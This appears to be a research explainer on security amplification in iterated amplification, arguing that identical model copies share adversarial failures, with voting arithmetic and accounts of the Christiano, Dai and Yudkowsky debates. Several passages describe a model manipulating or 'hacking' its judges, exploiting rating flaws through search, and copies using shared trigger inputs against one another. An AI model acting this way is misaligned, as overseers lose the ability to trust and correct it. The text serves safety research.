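# Why identical copies of an AI model share adversarial vulnerabilities, and what that means for security amplification

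## Iterated amplification and the two ways a copy can fail

Security amplification is a proposal for making AI systems harder to attack. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later worked at OpenAI, put it forward in October 2016. The idea is to combine many copies of one AI model into a group, so that an input that makes the group behave badly is much harder to find than one that does the same to a single copy. The independence objection is that copies of one model fail on the same inputs, so an input that defeats one copy would defeat them all, and a group of a thousand would be no safer than a single copy. Whether the objection is justified depends largely on the type of failure. The proposal is part of a larger scheme, iterated amplification, and makes little sense outside it.

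### Training a model on the work of a group

Iterated amplification is a way to train a model on questions that no person can answer or grade well. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Human judgments of such designs may be far from the best possible, and learning from actual results would take ten years per data point. But a person can break the question into smaller ones about cost, routes and risks, and give those to a model.

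Christiano's October 2016 essay *Capability amplification* has a smaller example that shows the mechanism better. It describes a model that cannot tell whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks the model how to measure solubility, and the model answers that one sees how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar does (two kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. In this amplification step, the person uses three calls to the model to answer a question to which the model alone could only say "I don't know".

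It is also slow, since every answer takes several calls and a person's attention. In distillation, the trainers collect many questions with the group's answers and train one fast model to give the same answers directly. That model becomes the new assistant, the person can handle harder questions with its help, and the cycle repeats. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learns in a similar way, as Christiano pointed out in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). It chooses moves by a slow search of 1,600 steps and trains a network to predict the result of the search.

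In the notation of Christiano and colleagues, H is the human, X is the model, and Amplify^H(X) is the group they form. H receives a question Q, asks X a subquestion Q₁, and gets back the answer A₁ = X(Q₁). H does this k times before giving a final answer A, and X learns from the pairs (Q, A). To spare the human, a second model learns to imitate H's part. X answers at random at first, so H is in effect working alone. As X learns to answer easy questions, H can use its answers to tackle slightly harder ones, so the group that X learns from keeps improving. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification, because the model only imitates the group. In another version, the group scores the model's work and the model is trained to get high scores, a difference that matters for security.

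The evidence that any of this works is thin. Christiano and colleagues tried it on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-coded program in place of the human. The model learned nearly as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the hand-coded program, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. This is a good result about learning, but the experiments included no attacks on the system. They also leave open whether people can split up real questions, as Christiano and colleagues point out, and OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes the idea as in its very early stages.

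### What copies have in common

A copy is another run of the same trained model. The copies in iterated amplification can run one after another on one machine, so using three copies is equivalent to calling the model three times with no memory between calls.

Every copy has the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to its input. Copies therefore share a training history and whatever blind spots came with it. They also share what Christiano calls a policy, the rule by which an agent turns what it sees into what it does.

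Two copies can still differ in their random draws and their contexts. A language model usually computes a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two copies may answer the same question differently. Their contexts may also differ, as in the solubility example, where one copy was asked about salt and the other about sugar. If both copies get the same input and the same random numbers, the second will give the same answer as the first.

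The 2018 paper calls the copies that answer subquestions "independent", which could mislead. The word here means that the copies have no position to defend, unlike in debate, a training method in which the model answering a subquestion is also defending a side. Nothing in the set-up makes the copies statistically independent, which would mean that one copy's mistake tells you nothing about whether the next copy will make it too.

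### Lapses and attacks

OpenAI illustrates decomposition with the defence of a computer network. A person splits the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The splitting continues until some tasks are as small as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Suppose the model misjudges one in every hundred lines.

That figure could describe a model that fails at random, with a 1% chance of misreading any line, so that a second reading will very probably correct a mistake. It could also describe a model that reads 99% of lines correctly every time and misreads the other 1% every time, no matter which copy reads them. The failure probability p(x) is the chance that one copy behaves badly when shown input x. In the first model, p(x) is 0.01 for every line. In the second, p(x) is 1 for 1% of the lines and 0 for the rest.

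An ordinary accuracy test cannot distinguish these models, because each makes about a hundred mistakes on 10,000 varied lines. If the test is repeated, the model that lapses makes mostly new mistakes, while the other makes the same hundred again. An intruder facing random lapses has to be lucky with every line he leaves behind. If the failures are consistent, he needs to learn which lines the model misreads and then write his own to match.

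An attack is an input on which a model behaves badly all or much of the time, usually one found by deliberate search. A group of copies has a shared vulnerability when the same attack works on all of them. Real models fall between the two extremes, with p(x) tiny on most inputs, middling on some and close to 1 on a few.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano posed the two failures as separate problems, in essays published within a week of each other. He addressed lapses first because amplification makes them worse. If a group relies on ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of going wrong, and any one bad decision spoils the result, the group fails almost 10% of the time. If a new model learns to imitate that group, errors included, and a second group relies on ten of the new model's decisions, the second group fails about 63% of the time. After one more round, failure is almost certain.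 The toy experiments showed a mild form of this. The group was slightly less accurate on problems of a given depth than the model was on problems one level shallower, because the group needed several shallower answers to be right at once.

Reliability amplification starts with an agent whose policy is drawn at random. With probability 1 − ε the policy behaves well, and with probability ε it may be actively hostile. The goal is to combine such agents into a group of similar ability that behaves badly with some probability δ much smaller than ε. Christiano's candidate method was a vote among three agents.

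The definition requires a good policy to be good on every input. Strictly speaking, a model that misreads one particular log line every time fails this condition, rather than meeting it with a small ε. The definition therefore does not cover attacks, and Christiano acknowledged this when he referred readers to security amplification for policies that are mostly good but fail on a small fraction of inputs.

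An agent can be slightly wrong in many ways, so it is odd to treat good behaviour as something it either has or lacks. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano addressed this problem by saying that his earlier arguments about "benign" agents should have been about corrigible ones. A corrigible agent is honest and cooperative with the people it works for, keeps them informed, helps them find and correct its mistakes, and leaves them in control. It may have a somewhat wrong idea of what its users want, but it can still work out that they would like that idea to improve, so it tends to repair small errors instead of compounding them. The argument then only has to count the discrete events in which an agent stops being corrigible at all. Christiano called this account "not at all formal" and granted that an agent that learns corrigibility by training can lose it through the ordinary failures of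 trained systems. Corrigibility therefore defines which failures to count, but it doesn't protect the agent against an attack.

### Security amplification

Christiano needed a measure other than a failure rate for attacks, so he defined the security of a policy as the difficulty of finding an input on which it behaves badly. Behaving badly means roughly that the policy fails to do even approximately what its users want. He preferred this measure to the share of all possible inputs that are bad, because a bad input can be extremely rare and still easy to find. In his example, an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". A random string of 21 letters and spaces matches that phrase about once in 10³⁰ tries, but anyone who has learned the phrase can type it in a few seconds.

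The problem is then to use a policy A to build a significantly more secure policy A⁺. A⁺ may use much more computation than A. If one run of A takes a second, A⁺ may take a day, which is enough time for 86,400 runs of A even if they go one after another. Finding an attack may be hard by one measure and easy by another, and Christiano asked only that the difficulty increase by some reasonable measure.

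He did insist that each step multiply the difficulty of an attack rather than add a fixed amount to it. Suppose an attacker needs one hour to break the original model. If every round of amplification adds an hour, the attack takes 21 hours after twenty rounds. If every round doubles the time, it takes about a million hours, or 120 years. The proposal should be held to this demanding standard, and a group that makes an attack only slightly harder does not meet it.

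Christiano also thought security amplification was probably hopeless if random inputs already make the starting model fail with significant probability. He believed humans are secure enough to serve as the starting point, at least in the sense that one person cannot reliably exploit another. His candidate method was meta-execution, which splits a task so that no copy looks at the whole input.

Christiano wanted security amplification because the process starts from human judgment, which can be corrupted. People misjudge things when somebody tricks or threatens them, or when the software they use to give their judgments has a bug. A model that imitates people well will be misled by the same inputs. Christiano planned to train a model on human judgment, amplify its security, train a new model on the more secure group of copies, and repeat until few of the human weaknesses were left. The models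 need not become more capable along the way.

Besides protecting against hostile outsiders, Christiano hoped secure agents could act as judges, scoring the results of a very large search for good plans or designs. A search that rewards whatever a judge approves of tends to find cases where the approval is unreasonable, even if nobody intends it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, rates several training schemes by the risk that the main model exploits the helper models that train or check it. It rates reinforcement learning on a learned reward as high risk and imitative amplification as medium. In imitative amplification, the main model has a high ability to exploit its helpers but little incentive to, because it is copying them and not competing for their approval. The paper describes its ratings as subjective, but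 the reasoning behind them is sound. The medium rating is less reassuring for amplification than it looks, because Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use the group of copies to define a reward and train the model to maximise it, which would restore the incentive to exploit the helpers.

According to Christiano, security amplification followed by distillation removes only the weaknesses that came from the human overseer. It does not remove those that the learning process adds, and it cannot help if the model is unable to represent a secure policy. A swindler's story that fools a careful person, and therefore also fools a model trained to imitate that person, exploits an inherited weakness. If the model fails completely on a string of gibberish that any person would ignore, that weakness came from training.

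For weaknesses of that second origin, Christiano looked to other methods, including adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail and the trainers then train the model on them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tried this on a classifier meant to filter descriptions of injuries out of generated text, with a software tool to help the human adversaries. Christiano worried that each new failure might take twice as long to find as the one before, so that failures the testers had never found would eventually occur in the world. By 2018 he had also become too pessimistic about implicit ensembles, which try to get the benefit of many different models from a single network, and had dropped them from his list of remedies.

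This limit is hard to escape because each round of the scheme amplifies first and trains afterwards. The finished model therefore always comes straight out of a training step, and every copy of it shares whatever weaknesses that step added.

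## Three copies vote on the same input

Christiano proposed correcting random lapses by having three agents vote. This works well when failures are random, but it doesn't help on an input that makes every copy fail.

### How the vote works

The scheme draws three agents from the same source and lets them talk for a while, and then each proposes an action. They hold an approval vote, in which each agent may approve any number of the three proposals. The group chooses the proposal with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

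Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of being hostile (ε = 0.01). All three are good 97% of the time, and then any of their proposals will do. Two or three are hostile about 0.03% of the time, and Christiano gave up on those cases. The remaining case, with one hostile agent and two good ones, occurs 2.9% of the time.

If the group picked one of the three proposals at random, it would be no safer than a single agent, because each member is hostile 1% of the time. The group does better only if the good agents can recognise each other, or a good proposal, more often than chance. Suppose that when one agent is hostile, the two good agents approve each other's proposals as well as their own and reject the hostile one. Each good proposal then gets at least two approvals and the hostile one gets at most one, so the group's failure rate drops to 0.03%. But if every agent approves only its own proposal,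 the vote is a three-way tie and the group has to pick at random again.

In general, the chance that at least two of the three agents are hostile is 3ε² − 2ε³, so voting could reduce the failure rate from ε to roughly 3ε². Christiano called a reduction of this order the best case. He thought it more likely that good agents would miss some bad proposals and that the vote would divide the failure rate by some constant. Repeating the procedure could still reduce the rate substantially.

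Voting also has to prevent more failures than amplification adds. With a best-case vote on each of its ten decisions, the group described earlier fails about 0.3% of the time instead of almost 10%, which is also below the 1% failure rate of a single unaided decision. With such votes, a group that relies on ten decisions fails less often than a single unaided decision whenever ε is below about one in thirty.

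Voting has a price, though, since agents that spend time arguing and criticising each other's proposals have less time to think about the task. Suppose a round of voting divides the failure rate by R and costs an amount Δ of capability, while a round of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and adds Δ′ of capability. Some mixture of the two improves both reliability and capability if

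Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

Amplification must gain more capability per unit of reliability lost than voting loses per unit of reliability gained. Christiano found this "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing".

### What the agents must be able to do

Engineers have long protected computers against faults by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. This works because every working computer gives the same number. Three good agents asked for a plan may give three different good plans, leaving no majority. In Christiano's example, an agent picks at random among 100 possible answers, 99 good and one bad. If copies with good answers can't agree on one, voting can't separate the bad answer from the others or reduce the failure rate below 1%.

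Agreement is harder still when the agents have to take a series of actions. An agent's first move may make sense only as part of a plan the others don't know. If the group adopts that move and the agent then fails, the other two cannot continue the plan. Christiano concluded that the agents would need to build a shared plan that any of them could continue. He put the approval vote into his prototype code anyway, and moved the problem from the heading "FIXME: will fail" to the heading "TODO: needs improvement".

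The agents must also be roughly equal in ability. Three agents are about three times as likely as one to include a hostile agent (3ε instead of ε). A lone hostile agent may be unable to get its own proposal through, but it can tip the vote between the other two agents' proposals towards one with a hidden flaw. If the other two are about as capable as the hostile agent, they can counteract this by favouring the better proposal, but if it is much cleverer than they are, they won't see the flaw. Christiano's extreme example was a discussion between two humans and a malicious superintelligence.

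Copies of one model meet this condition better than most groups because they have the same weights and therefore the same abilities. But the shared weights are also the reason to expect them to fail on the same inputs.

### Two readers object

A reader asked whether Christiano's proposal relied on independent results, and added, "You can't take 3 identical agents and combine them usefully." Christiano agreed and pointed out that his definition requires a benign policy to be benign on all inputs.

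This assumes a lot. Copies of a model have the same weights and differ only in their random numbers, so drawing new random numbers amounts to drawing a new policy. If 99% of those draws give a policy that behaves well on every input, then no input can make a copy fail more than 1% of the time. The definition therefore caps p(x) at ε for every x, which rules out attacks.

Voting among three copies with the same weights can help if each copy draws its own random numbers and the failures come from unlucky draws. Voting adds nothing if the copies share their random numbers, or if the input alone determines whether they fail.

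Another reader noticed that the vote makes failure even more likely on questions where the agent is already very likely to fail, and recognised this as the problem of security amplification. An agent that turns hostile would presumably do so because of something it had read, so the reader asked why any chance of failure should remain if the agent's inputs are too small and harmless to have that effect.

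Christiano later partly answered this with an illustration using copies of himself. He supposed that one day in a million, he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A group of copies could cut that to one day in a billion, because the urge is very unlikely to strike several of them at once. An unlucky random draw could cause a similar lapse in a language model. This is easy to believe of small slips, but harder to believe of a sudden turn to hostility that nothing in the input prompted.

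He then described the opposite case, in which a clever argument might convince a copy of him to sabotage the group's work. If ten copies see the same argument, all ten misbehave. The independence objection therefore comes from the person who made the proposal, and he took it as the reason why security amplification needs its own method.

### The vote on a single input

A majority vote lets us state the disagreement precisely. It simplifies Christiano's scheme by leaving out the discussion and treating every answer as either good or bad. The group fails if at least two of its three copies give a bad answer.

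All three copies see the same input x, and each draws its own random numbers. Nothing else differs between them, so for that particular input they fail independently, each with probability p = p(x). A given pair fails while the third copy does not with probability p²(1 − p). There are three such pairs, and all three copies fail with probability p³, so the group fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

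If a single copy fails with probability p = 0.01, the group fails with probability 0.000298, about 34 times less often. At p = 0.5, the vote makes no difference. At p = 0.6, the group fails with probability 0.648, more often than a single copy, and at p = 1 it fails every time.

Adding copies makes the more likely outcome on an input even more likely. With p = 0.4, three copies fail 35% of the time and 101 copies about 2%. With p = 0.6, the failure rate rises from 65% to about 98%. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) applies the same formula to programs written by separate teams and shows that, as the group grows, its failure probability tends to 0 on inputs where p is below one half and to 1 on inputs where p is above it. A very large group of voting copies therefore almost always does what a single copy would do more often than not on the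 same input.

Computer scientists use the same arithmetic to make randomised algorithms as reliable as they like. If an algorithm is right at least two thirds of the time on every input, repeating it and taking the most common answer makes the probability of error fall exponentially with the number of runs. But an accuracy test on a neural network doesn't show that the network meets this condition on every input.

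The vote offers some protection against weak attacks. Suppose an attacker has an input with p = 0.1 and can submit it as often as he likes. On average, he needs ten tries to succeed against one copy, about 36 against the majority of three, and about 740,000 against the majority of 21. But he can overcome this protection by finding an input with p above one half, because adding copies then raises his chance of success.

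Leaving out the discussion matters when p is in the middle of its range. Suppose again that p = 0.6. If one good copy could always correct the other two, the group would fail only when all three copies failed, which happens 22% of the time. If instead one bad copy could always corrupt the other two, the group would fail 94% of the time. The simple majority figure of 65% lies between these extremes, and we can't tell from the formula which is closer to the truth. At p = 1 this uncertainty disappears, because all three proposals are bad and any rule that picks one of them picks a bad one.

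### Averages over many inputs

So far the input has been fixed. In ordinary use, inputs arrive more or less at random, and the copies no longer fail independently. If one copy fails, the input is probably difficult, so the next copy is more likely to fail too.

The size of the effect follows from one line of algebra. On a given input x, two copies both fail with probability p(x)². Averaging over random inputs, with E for the average and Var for the variance, gives

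E[p(x)²] = (E[p(x)])² + Var[p(x)].

The first term on the right is the product of the two failure rates, which would be the probability that both copies fail if their failures were independent. The second term is the variance of the failure probability across inputs. Since a variance is never negative, assuming independence can only make the pair look safer than it is.

The two models discussed earlier each misread 1% of log lines on average. In the first, p = 0.01 on every line, so the variance of p is zero and two copies both fail on 0.01% of lines. In the second, p = 1 on 1% of lines and 0 on the rest, so the variance is 0.0099 and two copies both fail on 1% of lines, a hundred times as often as in the first. The table adds two cases in between, with the same average failure rate of 1%.

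| Failure probability of one copy | Two copies both fail | At least two of three fail | Majority of a very large group fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 on every input | 0.01% | 0.03% | almost never |
| 0.1 on a tenth of inputs | 0.1% | 0.28% | almost never |
| 0.6 on a sixtieth of inputs | 0.6% | 1.08% | 1.67% |
| 1 on a hundredth of inputs | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The identity comes from Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which p(x) is the proportion of all the programs people might write for a task that would fail on input x. The mathematics is the same for copies with different random numbers. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures, however rare, are independent over random inputs only if this proportion is constant, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. Their example is two similar coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are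 equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

A difference of 0.01 is often harmful in a group. Eckhardt and Lee worked through an invented case in which about 99% of inputs defeat no program and even the worst inputs defeat only a tenth of them, for an average failure rate of 0.0002. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the majority's failure rate below one in a billion, but in this case it takes seventeen. In another invented case, which included a few inputs that defeat more than half of the programs, the failure rate was lowest with seven programs and rose when they added more.

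Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, draw the same distinction. Versions of a program that fail independently on any given input still fail together on a random input more often than independence would predict. They also note that a program that has failed once on a particular input will ordinarily fail on it every time until somebody fixes it. A model that uses no random numbers behaves the same way, so p(x) is always 0 or 1. Then p(x)² equals p(x), and two copies fail together exactly as often as one fails alone. For such a model, the objection is correct on every input and for any number of copies.

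The same problem arises in jury theory. Condorcet's theorem of 1785 holds that if each voter is right more often than not, and the votes are independent, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. But jurors who all hear the same forged confession can all be misled by it, so their votes are not independent. Dietrich, in *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, therefore assumes independence only conditional on the group's whole decision problem, including every circumstance that influences all the voters. For copies of a model, those circumstances include the shared input and the shared weights.

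This repair makes it harder to defend the other premise, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Voters who are usually right can be mostly wrong about a particular problem, and adding more of them then makes the majority less likely to be right. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. Copies of a model vote independently on a given input, but there is no guarantee that they are more likely to be right than wrong on it, even if they are right 99% of the time averaged over all inputs. When all inputs are considered together, their votes are no longer independent.

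### When somebody chooses the input

An attacker wants the input with the highest p(x) he can find, so the average p(x) over random inputs matters little to him.

Part of the independence objection can therefore be proved without any facts about neural networks. If p(x) = 1, every copy shown x fails, however many there are. If p(x) is between one half and 1, a majority vote of three copies fails more often than a single copy, and a vote of a larger group fails more often still. The proof assumes that all copies see the same x, so it doesn't cover a group whose members see altered versions of the input or only pieces of it.

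The theorem matters in practice only if there are inputs on which p(x) exceeds one half and someone can find them. Both conditions depend on the model, and neither follows from the formula. A model whose only failures were rare and random would be safe in a group of copies, even against an attacker who knew everything about the model.

It is hard to show that a model is like that. If testers try 100 million random inputs and see no failure, they can be fairly confident that the average failure rate is below about three in 100 million. But they have learned almost nothing about the worst input, which could be as rare as Christiano's phrase about solitaire. Christiano felt "pretty safe" that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful person, and "pretty unsafe" about 10³⁰. A deliberate search does better, but the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural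 Networks* argues that the space of inputs may be too large to search for every catastrophic behaviour. The center, which Christiano later founded, would rather estimate the probability of such failures without finding an example.

A search for high scores can find a judge's mistakes even without a human attacker. Christiano observed that reinforcement learning, which trains a model to obtain high rewards, has some built-in protection against random lapses. If the person who assigns the rewards fails 1% of the time at random, the average reward for any action shifts by only about 0.01, and the model should still avoid very bad actions. The protection disappears if the person always misjudges a particular action, because averaging over more judgments, or over more copies of the same judge, does not reduce the error.

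## Christiano and his critics on attackers who target the whole group

An attacker who knows that a group of copies will read his input gains little by fooling only one of them, so he looks for an input that defeats the whole group. From 2016 onwards, Christiano and his critics argued about whether any defence could withstand such an attacker. The answer depends partly on where the attack comes from. An outsider may hide a misleading argument in a document the copies must read. A model in training may come to give answers that its judges overrate, because training rewards whatever scores well. And a group searching for the best available plan may itself find one that looks best only because the copies misjudge it.

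### Does a safe AI have to withstand hostile inputs?

In 2016, shortly before he published his essay on security amplification, Christiano claimed that keeping AI systems under control and keeping them secure are basically the same problem. Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, hoped that controlling an AI would not literally require it to withstand adversarial inputs. Christiano replied that this depends on the attacker. He would be happy with a system that resisted any attacker no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce. A much stronger attacker can always get in, if only by breaking the system's physical security. Ordinary security flaws are worse, because an attacker can exploit them without being much smarter than the defender.

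Dai didn't see how this restriction made the problem easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system. One is to prove that it is secure, but a proof that used Christiano's restriction would need a mathematical definition of "no smarter than the best AI", which seemed very hard to write. The other is to find and fix the flaws before an attacker finds them. That fails against an attacker even slightly smarter than the testers, who can find flaws the testers missed.

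Christiano thought the only viable option was adversarial training, perhaps with red teams, which are groups assigned to attack the system. Dai objected that the kinds of flaw a red team finds depend on its abilities, so an AI with different abilities might find others. He also objected that somebody has to tell the red team which outcomes count as catastrophic, and people will fail to recognise some of them.

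Both objections become more serious if the red team consists of copies of the model it tests. Such a team has exactly the model's abilities. If copies also decide which outputs are bad, an input that misleads the model may also mislead them, in which case the failure never reaches the training data.

Christiano's restriction to attackers no smarter than the best AI also protects less than it seems to, because a crude search may be enough to find an attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that many algorithms that generate attacks are far simpler than the networks they defeat.

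Christiano's longer answer was a first sketch of security amplification. He wanted each step to preserve a property like this: the agent behaves well with high probability on any distribution of inputs that is easy enough to sample from. If D is a method of producing inputs and C is the attacker's budget, the property is

E_D[p(x)] ≤ ε for every D that costs at most C,

where E_D is the average over the inputs that D produces. An accuracy test checks this for a single D, such as ordinary questions from users. Christiano's property has to hold for every affordable D, including a deliberate search for attacks. He granted that the agent might always fail on some inputs, but hoped that repeated rounds would make this set exponentially small.

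The effort counted for D has to include the work of discovering the attack. A program that just prints "not playing solitaire" runs in an instant, so if only running time counted, Christiano's imaginary agent would fail the test at almost any budget. An attacker targeting a group of copies has to do this work only once, because the same phrase works on all of them until somebody retrains the model.

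Christiano admitted that his sketch didn't use the assumption that the attacker isn't too powerful, so Dai's question about how that assumption could help went unanswered.

Another reader pointed out that an AI may be better placed to attack itself than any outsider. Suppose it fails only when its input contains a certain password. Outsiders would have great trouble producing that password, but the AI may be able to. If so, every copy can, because they all have the same weights. A red team of outsiders could test the group for years without finding the password that one copy could use against the others.

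### A group that manipulates its own members

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned in a 2018 critique of Christiano's scheme that the danger could come from inside the group. He imagined a system built from copies that imitate people with an IQ of 90, each working for a single day. If the system as a whole were much smarter than its members, and its training rewarded it for getting them to report high approval, Yudkowsky expected it to "hack" them, since people "are not secure systems". Such training favours anything that raises the reported approval, and for a sufficiently capable system, manipulating the members may be easier than doing good work.

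Christiano agreed that this would put the scheme "back to square one". Members with good intentions can together run a search that produces results none of them would want. He said amplification works only if the group becomes more capable without running such a search. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can split intellectual work into parts, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

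His plan was to avoid creating the pressure to manipulate in the first place. He would start with weak agents that don't search for harmful things, combine them in a way that adds ability but no harmful search, and repeat. A later critic objected that there is always some such pressure, even between an ordinary employer and employee. Christiano answered that removing the pressure was his goal and that he had never claimed to have achieved it. He listed three ways it could return:

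- People in the group may run powerful searches on purpose, because they need the results to compete.
- Some ideas may spread through the group because they are good at spreading.
- A member may sometimes start pursuing harmful goals, either at random or in response to a particular situation.

A vote can help with a lapse, such as a random turn towards harmful goals. Ideas that spread through a group of copies are harder to stop. If a message persuades one copy to pass it on, it will probably persuade the next one too, because they have the same weights. The attacker then needs to reach only one copy directly.

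Yudkowsky did see one great attraction in the scheme. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, with nothing harmful hidden in it. Training an AI on results gives no such assurance. In his example, an AI writes a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also makes the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals. It is easy to check that the program solves the cube but hard to check that it does nothing else.

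Both men thought perfect imitation was unrealistic. Christiano therefore wanted a smarter overseer with some insight into the model's reasoning. One way to get that insight was to share weights between the model and a second agent that explains the model's behaviour. Shared weights would help the defence here by making it harder for the model to have information its overseer lacks.

### Ability and incentive

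Yudkowsky's argument requires a system that has both the ability and the incentive to manipulate its judges. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers the two separately and rates imitative amplification high on ability but low on incentive, for reasons that are directly relevant to copies.

A copy that asks other copies for help has little incentive to attack them, because it wants useful answers and so does best to avoid questions likely to make them fail. It is well able to attack them, though, because it knows its own weaknesses, which the others share. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* adds that recognising an attack may be easier than inventing one, so the copies might catch each other's attacks. But if one answer in the tree of questions is adversarial, it can "infect" the rest.

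The low rating applies only to attacks that come from the training scheme. An outside attacker has his own incentive. If he puts a misleading argument in the original question, a copy can pass it on in good faith when it asks for help with the task.

Defences differ for the same reason. Developers can keep outsiders away from an AI in training by cutting it off from the internet or restricting who may use it, but they can't cut a judge off from the model it has to judge. They can instead limit what the model learns about the judge, or periodically return the model to an earlier stage of training while keeping the improved judge. With these resets, developers can tolerate a new attack fooling the judge once, as long as the same attack doesn't work again afterwards. Resets don't help against an outsider who needs to succeed only once.

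Tools that check a finished model carry less risk, because the model gets no reward for fooling them and can't practise against them. But if a developer changes the training and tries again whenever the model fails a check, the process may eventually produce a model that passes because the check misses its faults.

### Searching for the best answer

By 2019 Christiano favoured training the model partly on rewards, since a model may not be able to imitate a group much more capable than itself. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) describes the aim as finding the answer that the amplified overseer (a person helped by copies of the model) would rate highest. Dai questioned this aim for a model that is supposed to imitate the overseer. If the overseer deliberately looks at only a few answers because a longer search would be dangerous, a faithful imitator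 should do the same.

In another exchange that year, Dai asked what would happen if the overseer's ratings had a security hole. With enough computation, reinforcement learning would eventually find it by chance, receive a high reward and learn to exploit it again. Christiano suggested that keeping the trained model close to one that imitates people might help, but he mainly argued that the hole would need fixing anyway. Searching through many actions for the one with the highest score is a good way to make decisions, and a system that didn't search this way would lose to its competitors. Amplification also strengthens whatever searching the people in the group already do.

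A little arithmetic shows why the length of the search matters. Suppose the judge gives a top score to one bad plan in every million, and no sound plan scores as high. A search through N random plans then picks a bad one with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N.

The chance that the search ends in a bad plan is 0.01% with 100 plans and 63% with a million. With ten million, it almost certainly does. Replacing the judge with a thousand copies changes none of these figures if every copy overrates the same plans.

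One of the restrictions Christiano had in mind resembles quantilizing, which means choosing at random from, say, the best-rated 1% of the actions a person might take. If one in a million of all the actions the person might take is bad and overrated, the chance of choosing such an action is at most one in ten thousand, however long the search runs. But the system also gives up most of the benefit of finding the very best action.

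Dai thought a search run by the overseer would be safer than one built into training. An overseer who knows the situation can decide how many plans to consider and how to avoid generating ones that might exploit a flaw in the ratings, while a training process follows whatever precautions its designer chose in advance. The figures above support him on the size of the search, since considering 100 plans is far safer than considering ten million. But an overseer can avoid generating plans that exploit a flaw only by having some idea where the flaw is, and a group of copies may have no member who knows.

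Christiano hoped to solve the problem mostly through security amplification. Dai had already taken that into account, and his remaining worry was that the overseer would make mistakes in splitting up the tasks.

### When people make the same mistake every time

The participants in these exchanges mostly treated the judge's weaknesses as something to remove. Researchers working on debate have since asked whether a training method can still work if some of them remain.

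*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a debate between two models, Alice and Bob. Alice splits a claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one a person can judge directly.

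This is meant to stop a dishonest debater from burying an error where nobody can find it, much as a programmer who puts a whole task into one giant function may know it is full of bugs without knowing where they are. Bob doesn't have to find the error in Alice's argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that he can choose estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth, so a dishonest Alice does no better than chance at spotting his errors and gains almost nothing by lying. An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that tiny changes in the estimates don't overturn it.

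A reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, answered that Alice and Bob should be the same model or similar ones, so that Alice can't hide things from Bob. Christiano saw the same advantage in an overseer that shares weights with the model. Irving conceded that this fails if Alice is a very different or stronger model. Using different models might remove a shared blind spot, but it can also give one of them knowledge that the other lacks.

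The human judge shares no weights with either model. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, considered a case in which people always rate negative-sounding claims as improbable and positive-sounding ones as probable. Alice writes the claims and chooses which one to pursue, so she can exploit this bias. Bob loses if he disagrees with the judge, and if he copies the judge's ratings, Alice can arrange the claims so that they contradict each other. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue. Even if people judged every claim in the whole argument, the result could still be wrong, and debate only reaches that result with less work.

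*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested whether debate can correct a judge's mistakes, using questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, with people and weaker models as judges. In one version, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, although the drop could be chance (p = 0.068). These results measure accuracy on a small set of topics, and we can't infer from them how a judge would do against a debater trained at length to exploit its mistakes.

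*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), published a month before the prover-estimator post, proposed a partial remedy. Repeating a question corrects random errors, but if people always get that question wrong, the debate has to reach its conclusion through other questions. Irving assumes that people err on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that no one knows which ones. Bob may then overrule the person's answers on any set of up to a fraction ε of the questions. If Alice still wins, her argument would have held up under any pattern of errors of that size.

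The set of questions Bob wants to overrule is too large to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. For each question, Cliff decides whether to overrule the answer and is then reset. Because Cliff always starts from the same state, he can't change his policy to suit how the debate is going.

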